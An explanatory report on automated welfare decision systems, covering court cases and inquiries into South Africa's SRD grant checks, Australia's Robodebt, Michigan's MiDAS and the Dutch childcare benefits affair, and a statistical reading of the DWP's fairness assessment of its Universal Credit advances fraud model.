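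TennCare changed some practices before the ruling. In 2020 it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had stopped receiving SSI before it relied on that information. It also rewrote parts of its letters during the lawsuit. Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* quotes Crenshaw's finding that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage.

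### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant, which now pays R370 (about $23) a month to people aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. This is well below the food poverty line, which allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) gives as R855.

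The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the grant's regulations in the High Court, and Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025. The main problem was that the rules required SASSA to rely on unsuitable checks, not that the software had departed from the rules.

#### How SASSA checks a claim

Regulations issued in April 2022 allowed people to apply only online. The form asks how applicants get basic necessities and how much money they received in the past month, including gifts. SASSA then checks government records, including those of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also checks with the applicant's bank. If more than R624 has gone into the account that month, the applicant does not get the grant. These checks are a form of data matching, because SASSA looks for evidence of actual income, although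 the regulations call them a "proxy means test".

In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted that the government records were unreliable. Someone could stay on the student aid or unemployment insurance list after the payments had ended, and SASSA could refuse the grant without finding out why the name was there. The state argued that applicants should keep their details up to date. Twala called this "absurd", since the databases belong to the government.

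The bank check has a different weakness. It counts deposits regardless of their purpose. Suppose Thandi, an invented applicant, has no income, and her brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. She loses that month's grant even though none of the money is hers to live on. If she passes the money to a cousin who has also applied, the cousin may lose the grant too. Some applicants share an account with relatives, so one person's wages can count against another.

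Thandi could appeal within 90 days, but again only online. The regulations barred her from submitting any evidence that she had not given with her application, such as a message from her brother or a receipt from the pharmacy, yet the form had given her no way to upload it. The state conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow, but argued that a wider one would be enough to correct wrongful refusals.

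In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports that, according to the organisations bringing the case, the databases had a 33% error rate, meaning wrongful exclusions, and 99% of appeals failed. The second figure could mean that nearly all the original refusals were right, or that appeals repeated the same checks and allowed no new evidence, so even wrongful refusals were nearly always upheld.

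#### The fall in recipients

Accounts of the case often say that the number of recipients fell from about 16 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, blames the new digital process for the fall. Twala gives both numbers, but they do not measure the same thing. More than 16 million people benefited during the grant's early stages, while 5.6 million is the number of approvals in April 2022. The monthly figures in the judgment make a fairer comparison:

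| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Approvals almost halved between March and April 2022 because applications fell, while the share of applications that succeeded did not change. The figures don't show why applications fell. The online-only rule may have kept people away, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The April total may also leave out people who applied later, because the government issued the regulations on 22 April.

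The government raised the limit to R624 after Black Sash, a human rights organisation, took it to court. By March 2023 applications had mostly recovered, but a smaller share were approved. This could be because of the bank and database checks, or because more people who did not qualify applied.

#### The ruling

Section 27 of South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance. The state must take reasonable steps to fulfil that right over time, within its available resources. Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. But he held that the checks must keep out people who are not entitled to the grant, and that the state may not save money by using the checks to exclude eligible people.

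He concluded that the state had done this. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit but budgeted for only 10.5 million. The National Treasury denied any improper purpose and said the online process existed to prevent fraud and screen out people who did not qualify.

Twala struck down the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so a gift or one-off payment does not count. He also found the R624 limit and the size of the grant unconstitutional because inflation had eroded both, and ordered the government to plan increases. But he allowed the questions on the application form, because SASSA could ask about all the money a person received and then ignore what was not income.

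The Minister of Social Development issues the regulations with the agreement of the Minister of Finance, and the Treasury argued that this gave it a veto. In the same ruling, Twala held that the finance minister's agreement covers the budget and does not include the power to dictate rules that keep down the number of recipients.

He did not say how SASSA should check incomes instead. An editor's note in allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* points out that SASSA's system cannot tell income from other deposits, and that it is unclear how the system could do so. SASSA might keep the bank check but let people explain a deposit before it refuses them. That would still be a huge job, because 5.7 million of the applications in March 2023 were not approved.

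#### The cost and the appeal

The state's main defence was that it could not afford a more generous system. It told the High Court that ignoring gifts and loans would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant, but in another passage Twala describes R60 billion as the new total. The figure is more plausible as a total. At R370 a month, R60 billion pays for about 13.5 million people. Adding that many to the 8.3 million approved in March 2023 would give nearly 22 million recipients, more than the government's own estimate of how many people were below the limit. Twala called the state's cost estimates highly speculative and held that saving money could not justify excluding people who were entitled to the grant.

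He gave the state leave to appeal because of the "complexity and seriousness" of the case, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard it on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury now put the cost at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. These figures therefore give little indication of the cost of correcting the checks alone. The lawyer for the two organisations replied that the state had presented the highest possible costs and that his clients were asking for gradual increases. He said the R20 rise in 2024 would have cost about R2 billion.

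The state's lawyers also defended automation itself. About 15 million people were on the system, and one lawyer said having staff process them would cause "administrative paralysis". The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at a SASSA office. The state pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Gaffley's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers the judges its expertise. Gaffley argues that automated decisions need monitoring but are not unlawful in themselves.

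The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant to March 2028, but says it cannot finalise a permanent replacement until the court decides. About 8 million people receive the grant. The state told the appeal judges that SASSA still checks bank accounts and databases every month.

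### What the cases leave uncounted

A judge can find a system unlawful without knowing how many of its decisions were wrong. Tennessee's 179,000 defective letters gave people a poor explanation, but some of those people may have been ineligible. The plaintiffs in Arkansas put the cut in their hours at 43%, but that figure doesn't show how many hours each of them needed.

The South African organisations cited a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team, which suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. But the researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. A firmer estimate would require rechecking a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. Agencies can do this themselves, and Michigan later reviewed thousands of past decisions by its automated unemployment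 fraud system.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how many systems are faulty. Legal charities or campaigning organisations represented the plaintiffs in all four cases. Without such help, claimants may never challenge a faulty system in court, so it can attract as few lawsuits as an accurate one.

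## Public inquiries into automated debts and fraud accusations

Some of the worst failures of automated welfare have involved money that claimants had already received and usually spent. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands told large numbers of people to repay benefits, often years later, and many of them owed nothing. Official investigators have since examined all three systems.

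### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began in 2015 to recover overpayments from people thought to have under-reported their wages. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

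Australian law bases working-age benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total from each employer, covering a period of up to a financial year. DHS used software to compare that total with what the person had reported, and asked her to explain any difference online. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the total was right, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. The software recorded an overpayment wherever this averaged income was high enough to reduce her benefit.

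Suppose Liam earns A$26,000 between July and December and then loses his job. From January to June he claims Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, and correctly reports no earnings. If the rate stays at A$538.80 a fortnight, the amount for a single adult without children (YourLifeChoices, 2017), he receives A$7,004.40 over 13 fortnights. But his employer has reported the A$26,000 as income for the whole year, so the software assigns A$1,000 of income to each of 26 fortnights.

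Under the income test, the first A$104 of income does not affect the benefit. The next A$150 reduces it by 50 cents in the dollar, or A$75, and the remaining A$746 reduces it by 60 cents in the dollar, or A$447.60.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Pay per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$538.80 | A$16.20 |
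| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,793.80 |

DHS could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring Liam's bill to A$7,473.18. That is more than he received in benefits.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then became a student and claimed a study allowance. DHS averaged her wages over the whole year.

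Averaging works only when pay is steady, and few claimants had steady pay. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among claimants with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year. The share was about 5% for Newstart and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

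### What the scheme removed

DHS had matched benefit records with tax data for years. It used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer then checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay dates. An officer doing this for Liam would have found that he stopped work in December.

From September 2016, DHS sent about 20,000 letters a week. Claimants now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for a period five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, and some letters went to former claimants' old addresses. DHS could therefore have predicted that most debts would come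 from averaging. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. DHS had not tested the screens on claimants before launch. But fixing these faults would not have helped Liam, because the program divided his wages by 26, as officials had designed it to do.

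Ministers had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Some people had been overpaid, but DHS had not gathered the evidence to establish who or by how much, so these figures do not show how many people owed nothing.

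### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law based entitlements on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that DSS thought new legislation would be needed. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work on the proposal, including the legal changes.

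Eleven days later, the draft for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet's spending committee approved it that March. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped.

The scheme survived several more warnings:

- In early 2017, after newspapers had reported many false debts, a DSS lawyer wrote that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. The advice cited no statute or case to support this. DSS gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and at first withheld the 2014 advice.
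- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS recalculated those debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants could not cite them.
- In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

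In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November and settled Amato's case.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four in five reviews therefore took place after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, according to the Royal Commission, become apparent.

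### Misconduct findings and compensation

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In March 2026, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

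It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had led DHS. This does not mean they did their jobs well. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for failing to ensure Cabinet knew what it was approving, a criticism he rejected.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on the basis of that investigation. The anti-corruption body did not refer either case to prosecutors. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and some of the key admissions it relied on could not be used in a criminal court.

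Robodebt claimants settled a class action in 2020 and shared about A$112 million in 2022, on top of their refunds. Some later challenged that settlement because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence their lawyers had not seen. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 before deductions. The government also pays legal and administrative costs.

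Most individual payments may be much smaller. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people who had repaid some or all of a false debt. Those who had repaid nothing could get A$350 to A$1,000 if they proved another loss. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a physical or psychiatric injury. The government did not admit liability.

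The notice also proposed deducting A$71.25 million from the compensation to pay the company that had funded the lawsuit. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the funder had appealed over its share. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, just over thirteen years after the scheme's first trials.

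### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its system after auditors criticised the agency for catching too little fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that missed fraud and other mistakes had cost the state $260 million. The agency was also in debt after the 2008 recession, and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

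The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with information from employers and other records. When it found a discrepancy, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Someone who missed the deadline, or gave answers that fitted a set pattern, could receive a fraud finding without any official reading the file. Claimants who sued also said the system spread wages evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did.

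Fraud requires intent, and a discrepancy is weak evidence of it. The claimant may have misunderstood a question, or the employer may have entered the wrong date. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as enough to establish fraud, although the claimant might never have seen the questionnaire.

The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so a claimant accused of obtaining $1,000 by fraud could owe $5,000, plus interest. The state collected these debts from people's wages and tax refunds. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

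#### What the error rates measured

News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 92% or 93% of the time, but the two figures come from different checks. Open Minds reports that officials upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, which gives the 92%. People who appeal may have stronger cases than others, so the 92% figure could overstate the error rate.

The agency then rechecked about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made without staff and found no fraud in 93% of them. It also rechecked about 31,000 findings in which staff had some part, and 44% of those were wrong. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) describes a review of the cases of more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and never appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of those cases and refunded $20.8 million.

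The last result is especially useful because it covers people who had not appealed. An agency that took the lack of appeals as a sign that its decisions were accurate would have been wrong about most of them.

The 93% figure implies a precision of about 7% for the fully automated findings. It is not the false positive rate, which also depends on the honest claims that MiDAS did not flag. A reversal shows only that the agency could not support a finding of fraud. Some people whose findings were reversed may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

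Staff also approved thousands of false accusations, and the error rate in the cases they handled was 44%. This complicates the usual account of MiDAS as a system that failed when unsupervised. The cases staff handled may have differed in other ways from the fully automated ones, so the difference between their error rates does not measure the benefit of having a person involved.

#### Who paid

Claimants accused of fraud sued the state of Michigan in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could recover money for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October. Bridge Michigan reported that a judge gave final approval nearly nine years after the case began, and that more than 3,000 people would share the money. The average share is under $7,000, before any fees. Tens of thousands had received false fraud findings, but as Michigan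 Public (2022) explained, the settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money after a cut-off date.

In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants also sued companies that had worked on MiDAS, including FAST Enterprises and SAS, along with agency officials. Constitutional rights normally bind the state and not private businesses, so the claimants argued that the companies had been acting for the state when they helped automate its fraud decisions. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed due process claims against the officials to continue. The state, however, paid the $20 million.

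The agency kept using MiDAS after ending the automatic findings. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, staff manually reviewed nearly all of the 300,000 fraud referrals that the agency recorded between January 2020 and December 2022. But the agency still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open at the end of that period, and in nearly 80% of them it had not paid the claim, even though it had not accused the claimant of fraud.

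### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which parents to examine, but much of the financial damage came from how officials and courts applied the law.

#### The recovery rule

Parents who use registered childcare can receive a benefit that covers part of the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount after the year ends. During the affair, parents had to show that they had paid all of the remaining cost themselves. If they could not, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit.

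Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which a benefit covers €10,000 and she must pay €2,000 herself. She can prove that she paid €1,800 of her share but not the last €200. A proportionate rule might treat that €200 as unproven and reclaim a sixtieth of the benefit, about €167. The authority would instead demand the full €10,000. After three such years she would owe €30,000, even if her child had attended every day.

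The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this approach for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could consider whether full recovery was proportionate. The wording of the law had not changed, which suggests that the earlier severity was partly a choice about how to interpret it.

#### What officials did

Some investigations began with a person's suspicion. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to a few hundred families because they used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. In a 2017 report, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for treating the parents as suspects and stopping their payments before properly examining each case.

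Staff could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents with that label could not get the usual affordable repayment plan, so a missing receipt could lead to seized wages or the loss of a home.

#### What the model did

From 2013 to 2019 the authority also used a risk classification model. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to an official for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official did not receive the reasons for a high score. The authority could withhold payments during the check.

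One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals' entitlement to the benefit depends on their right to live in the country, so the tax authority had a reason to check residence status. But nationality alone does not establish residence status, and it is not evidence of fraud. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

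The regulator also found that officials had used nationality without the model. After a tip about possible fraud by a group of Ghanaian nationals, for example, officials had pulled up the records of all applicants with that nationality, which they could have done even with the model switched off.

The model therefore harmed some families by making them more likely to face a check because of who they were. Whether a check then ruined them depended on the recovery rule, the labels that staff applied and the courts. The main inquiries did not establish how many of the affected families came under suspicion because of a risk score, so the model's share of the total damage is unknown.

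#### Inquiries and redress

A Dutch parliamentary committee published its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers and officials, as well as parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding its strict application. The government resigned the following month. In 2024, a second, broader parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view of all three branches of the state in its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law").

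The Dutch government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, cancelled many debts and offered more to parents who could show larger losses. Applications closed at the end of 2023. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, many of whom were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. The €30,000 payment is far larger than Robodebt's fixed payments, though Dutch families could be told to repay several years of benefits at once.

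### A comparison of six American systems

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, asks why some systems come to punish claimants while others mainly help them. The study appeared in July 2026 and compares six state and county systems:

- MiDAS in Michigan
- unemployment fraud detection in New York
- Medicaid managed care in Illinois
- a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania
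- support for young people leaving foster care in Washington State
- homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County

Dedyaev examined each system at two or three points in its history, fourteen in all, using 52 documents such as audits, court rulings and news investigations. At each point he coded six features (84 entries in total), including the quality of the appeal process, the role of staff and who bore the consequences when the system wrongly flagged someone.

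He concludes that systems drift towards control through ordinary politics and that reversing the drift is slow and expensive. In his account, Michigan needed only one administrative decision to start accusing people automatically, but undoing it took nine years of lawsuits and new legislation. He attributes the drift partly to agencies finding it much easier to put a number on prevented fraud than on an averted crisis. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when the state's auditors asked.

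Los Angeles County is Dedyaev's main counterexample. Its model predicts who may become homeless so that staff can offer help. If the prediction is wrong, the county may spend money on someone who would have managed without it, but nobody loses a benefit or receives a bill. Dedyaev found no drift towards control in four years, and argues that the most important design choice is who bears the loss when the model is wrong.

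That argument fits the three scandals well. Liam had to find old payslips, accused workers in Michigan lost wages, and Dutch parents had to repay a year's benefit over a small gap in their records. The study is weaker as a test of the argument. Dedyaev defines whether a system leans towards support or control by who bears the consequences of its errors, then names the same feature as the decisive cause, so the result is partly built into the definition.

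Another limit is that he chose the six cases because each illustrated part of his theory, so they cannot show how common drift is. He also did all the coding himself, and no one else checked it. He acknowledges that conflicts leave more documents than quiet changes do, and that the Los Angeles coding is provisional because the results of an experiment there are not yet out. The paper is inconsistent about MiDAS, which it correctly dates to 2013 in one place but describes as emerging from the pandemic in another. The contrast between Michigan and Los Angeles also reflects more than a choice about which errors are worse, since Michigan's system was used to detect fraud and the one in Los Angeles to find people to help.

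### Software or policy

The three cases support two readings. The first is that the policies were at fault and software carried them out. In Australia, officials chose income averaging after their own lawyers had warned against it, and a manual version of Robodebt in 2015 already used tax data to raise debts when people did not respond. Dutch law and court rulings would have led to ruinous demands whether a model or an anonymous tip had started the investigation. In Michigan, findings that involved staff were often wrong too.

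On the second reading, software made these policies possible on a scale that officials could not have managed by hand. DHS could not have afforded to have officers examine hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies, and its savings forecast depended on removing the officers who did that work. Those officers had also been the main safeguard, because they asked about the dates before they raised a debt. Automation let agencies raise doubtful debts at almost no cost and left claimants to disprove them. In Michigan, the error rate was much higher where MiDAS had acted alone.

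If DHS had kept its data matching but asked employers for pay dates before raising a debt, most of the harm from averaging would have disappeared. If it had kept averaging but done the work by hand, each debt would have been just as unlawful, but far fewer people would have received one. So the Australian debts were wrong because of the policy, and there were so many of them largely because of the software. Michigan looks similar, although there is less evidence about its staff. Policy explains more of the Dutch case, because the recovery rule set the size of the debts and officials started some of the worst investigations. The clearest harm from the model was discrimination in whom the authority checked.

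In April 2017 the Ombudsman found many technical and practical problems with Robodebt, but reported that its business rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers quoted that report whenever someone asked whether the debts were legal.

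## Audits of fraud risk scores

Public bodies in Britain, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark have used risk scores to choose which benefit claims to check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has published figures on how its model affects different groups. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from journalists and campaigners.

### How Britain's advances model refers a request

A Universal Credit advance is a loan of up to one month's estimated benefit, which DWP recovers from later payments. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that after DWP began taking applications online, auditors found 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP's response included a machine-learning model for advances. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) pieced together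 the model's history from 51 freedom of information requests. DWP's own staff built it, and it went live in May 2022. In July 2025 it was still the only machine-learning model DWP was using on a large scale.

While a caseworker reviews a flagged request, the claimant may have to find and send more evidence. A refusal does not end the claim for Universal Credit, and the claimant can ask for an advance again. According to the National Audit Office, DWP uses the caseworkers' decisions to train the model.

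DWP also uses the low-scoring requests that it mixes in at random to estimate how much fraud the model misses. To judge the model, it combines random samples of low-scoring and high-scoring requests "in equal proportions" and compares the share of fraud in this combined sample with the share among all requests that the model rated high risk. In its fairness assessment of July 2025, DWP reports that the share among high-risk requests was 2.9 times the share in the combined sample, which it rounds to "around 3 times more effective".

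The phrase "in equal proportions" is ambiguous, and the meaning matters. Suppose DWP had mixed equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring requests. Half the sample would then have the model's own hit rate, so the model could not do much better than twice as well as the sample, even if no low-scoring request were fraudulent. A result of 2.9 makes sense only if DWP took the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results to the same effect. In that case the sample resembles all requests, and

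precision ≈ 2.9 × the share of all requests that are fraudulent.

DWP has published neither of those two quantities in the assessment.

### The fairness assessment of July 2025

DWP had already analysed the model for bias before the launch and found some evidence of bias against older claimants. It said this was to be expected, because fraudsters tend to claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment. That could explain a difference between claimants aged 24 and 26, but it cannot easily explain one between claimants aged 40 and 60, who get the same standard rate.

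A further analysis, from February 2024, became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP said at the time that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

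The 2025 assessment, which DWP published with its results, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, DWP calculated how often the model referred a request, and how often a caseworker then refused to pay. It divided each rate by the rate for a comparison group, usually the largest. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same rate. DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

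The ratios can be combined to estimate how often the model referred people whose requests staff later approved, but this also requires the precision for the comparison group, which DWP did not publish. If that precision is 30% and the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, caseworkers refuse 30 of the referred requests and approve 70.

People aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred, so the model refers 280 of every 10,000 requests from them. Their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal, a precision of 17.4%. Caseworkers refuse about 49 of the 280 and approve 231, so applicants in this age group were about 3.3 times as likely to face a needless check (231 divided by 70).

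In general, if *p* is the comparison group's precision, *r* the referral ratio and *c* the ratio for correct referrals, then

wrong-referral ratio = *r*(1 − *cp*) / (1 − *p*).

For the 55 to 65 group the answer is 2.9 if *p* is 10% and 4.0 if it is 50%. It cannot fall below 2.8, so the conclusion does not depend much on the assumption. The same calculation for the other groups, again with a precision of 30%, gives the last column of this table:

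| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ends in refusal | Likelihood of a wrong referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
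| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The highest ratio in the assessment is for people aged 66 and over, who were 49 times as likely to be referred. They make up only 0.1% of the requests because most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit, so DWP rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from this ratio.

#### What DWP treats as a good result

DWP regards a result as good if the two published ratios point in the same direction. The result for couples meets this standard because the model referred them less often and caseworkers refused them less often. But the refusal ratio is 0.24, so if caseworkers refused 30% of the single people whom the model referred, they refused only about 7% of the couples it referred. The model was worse at picking out couples than at picking out people aged 55 to 65, yet DWP treats the result for couples as a sign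 that the model works and the result for older people as a problem.

Nationality fails the test, because the model referred non-UK nationals far more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers refused about the same share of those referred in each group. This result can be read more favourably than DWP reads it. If a model referred each group in proportion to the fraud in it, referrals would be right about equally often in every group, as they were here. However, an honest applicant from abroad was still more than twice as likely to have her money held up. Equally accurate referrals and equal treatment of honest applicants are both reasonable measures of fairness, but they conflict here, and DWP would have to choose between them.

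DWP accepts that for some ages the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It still judges concerns about discrimination to be minimal, mainly because a person reviews every referral and the median delay is one day. But that median excludes honest people whom staff refused, and it does not show how long the slowest cases took.

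#### What the assessment could not test

DWP tested only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, age. It asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, but too few of the people the model referred had answered. DWP requires usable answers from at least 70% of a group to analyse them. This rule guards against misleading results, since people who answer may differ from those who don't, but it also leaves DWP with no result for race, sex or disability. DWP used reported illness, nationality and couple status to learn more about the model, but warns that none of them can stand in for a protected characteristic.

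Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as Trendall reports. That seems too strong for this model, because DWP could ask a random sample of referred claimants for the missing information, or match the records to another survey. Until it does something like this, it cannot know whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

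#### Who decides that a referral was correct

A referral counts as correct if the caseworker refused to pay, even if nobody proved fraud. A caseworker might refuse an organised fraudster with a stolen identity or an honest applicant who could not find her tenancy agreement in time, and both referrals would count as correct.

This affects the model as well as the statistics. Suppose caseworkers refuse recent migrants more often because their documents are unfamiliar. The model would learn that requests like theirs are risky and refer more of them, and the resulting refusals would seem to confirm its predictions. Hiding the score from caseworkers should stop them from just following it, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes they would make anyway. To measure those mistakes, DWP would need experienced staff to re-examine a sample of refusals and approvals.

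### Three times better than chance, and under £5 million

The National Audit Office reports that the model saved an estimated £4.4 million between April 2022 and March 2025. In a December 2025 letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP's most senior official wrote that the model had directly saved "less than £5.0m" over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about 2,300 refusals a year. In 2024–25, DWP made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

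These savings do not contradict the claim that the model is about three times better than chance. The multiple describes the requests that the model flags, and the savings depend on how many it flags. Big Brother Watch puts the number of requests that the model scores at almost a million a year. If it is a million, and refusals have run at a steady 2,300 or so, two possible levels of precision give these results:

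| | If precision is 10% | If precision is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests referred each year | 23,300 | 7,800 |
| Referred requests that staff approve | 21,000 | 5,400 |
| Share of all requests that are fraudulent | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Share of the fraud that the model catches | 7% | 2% |

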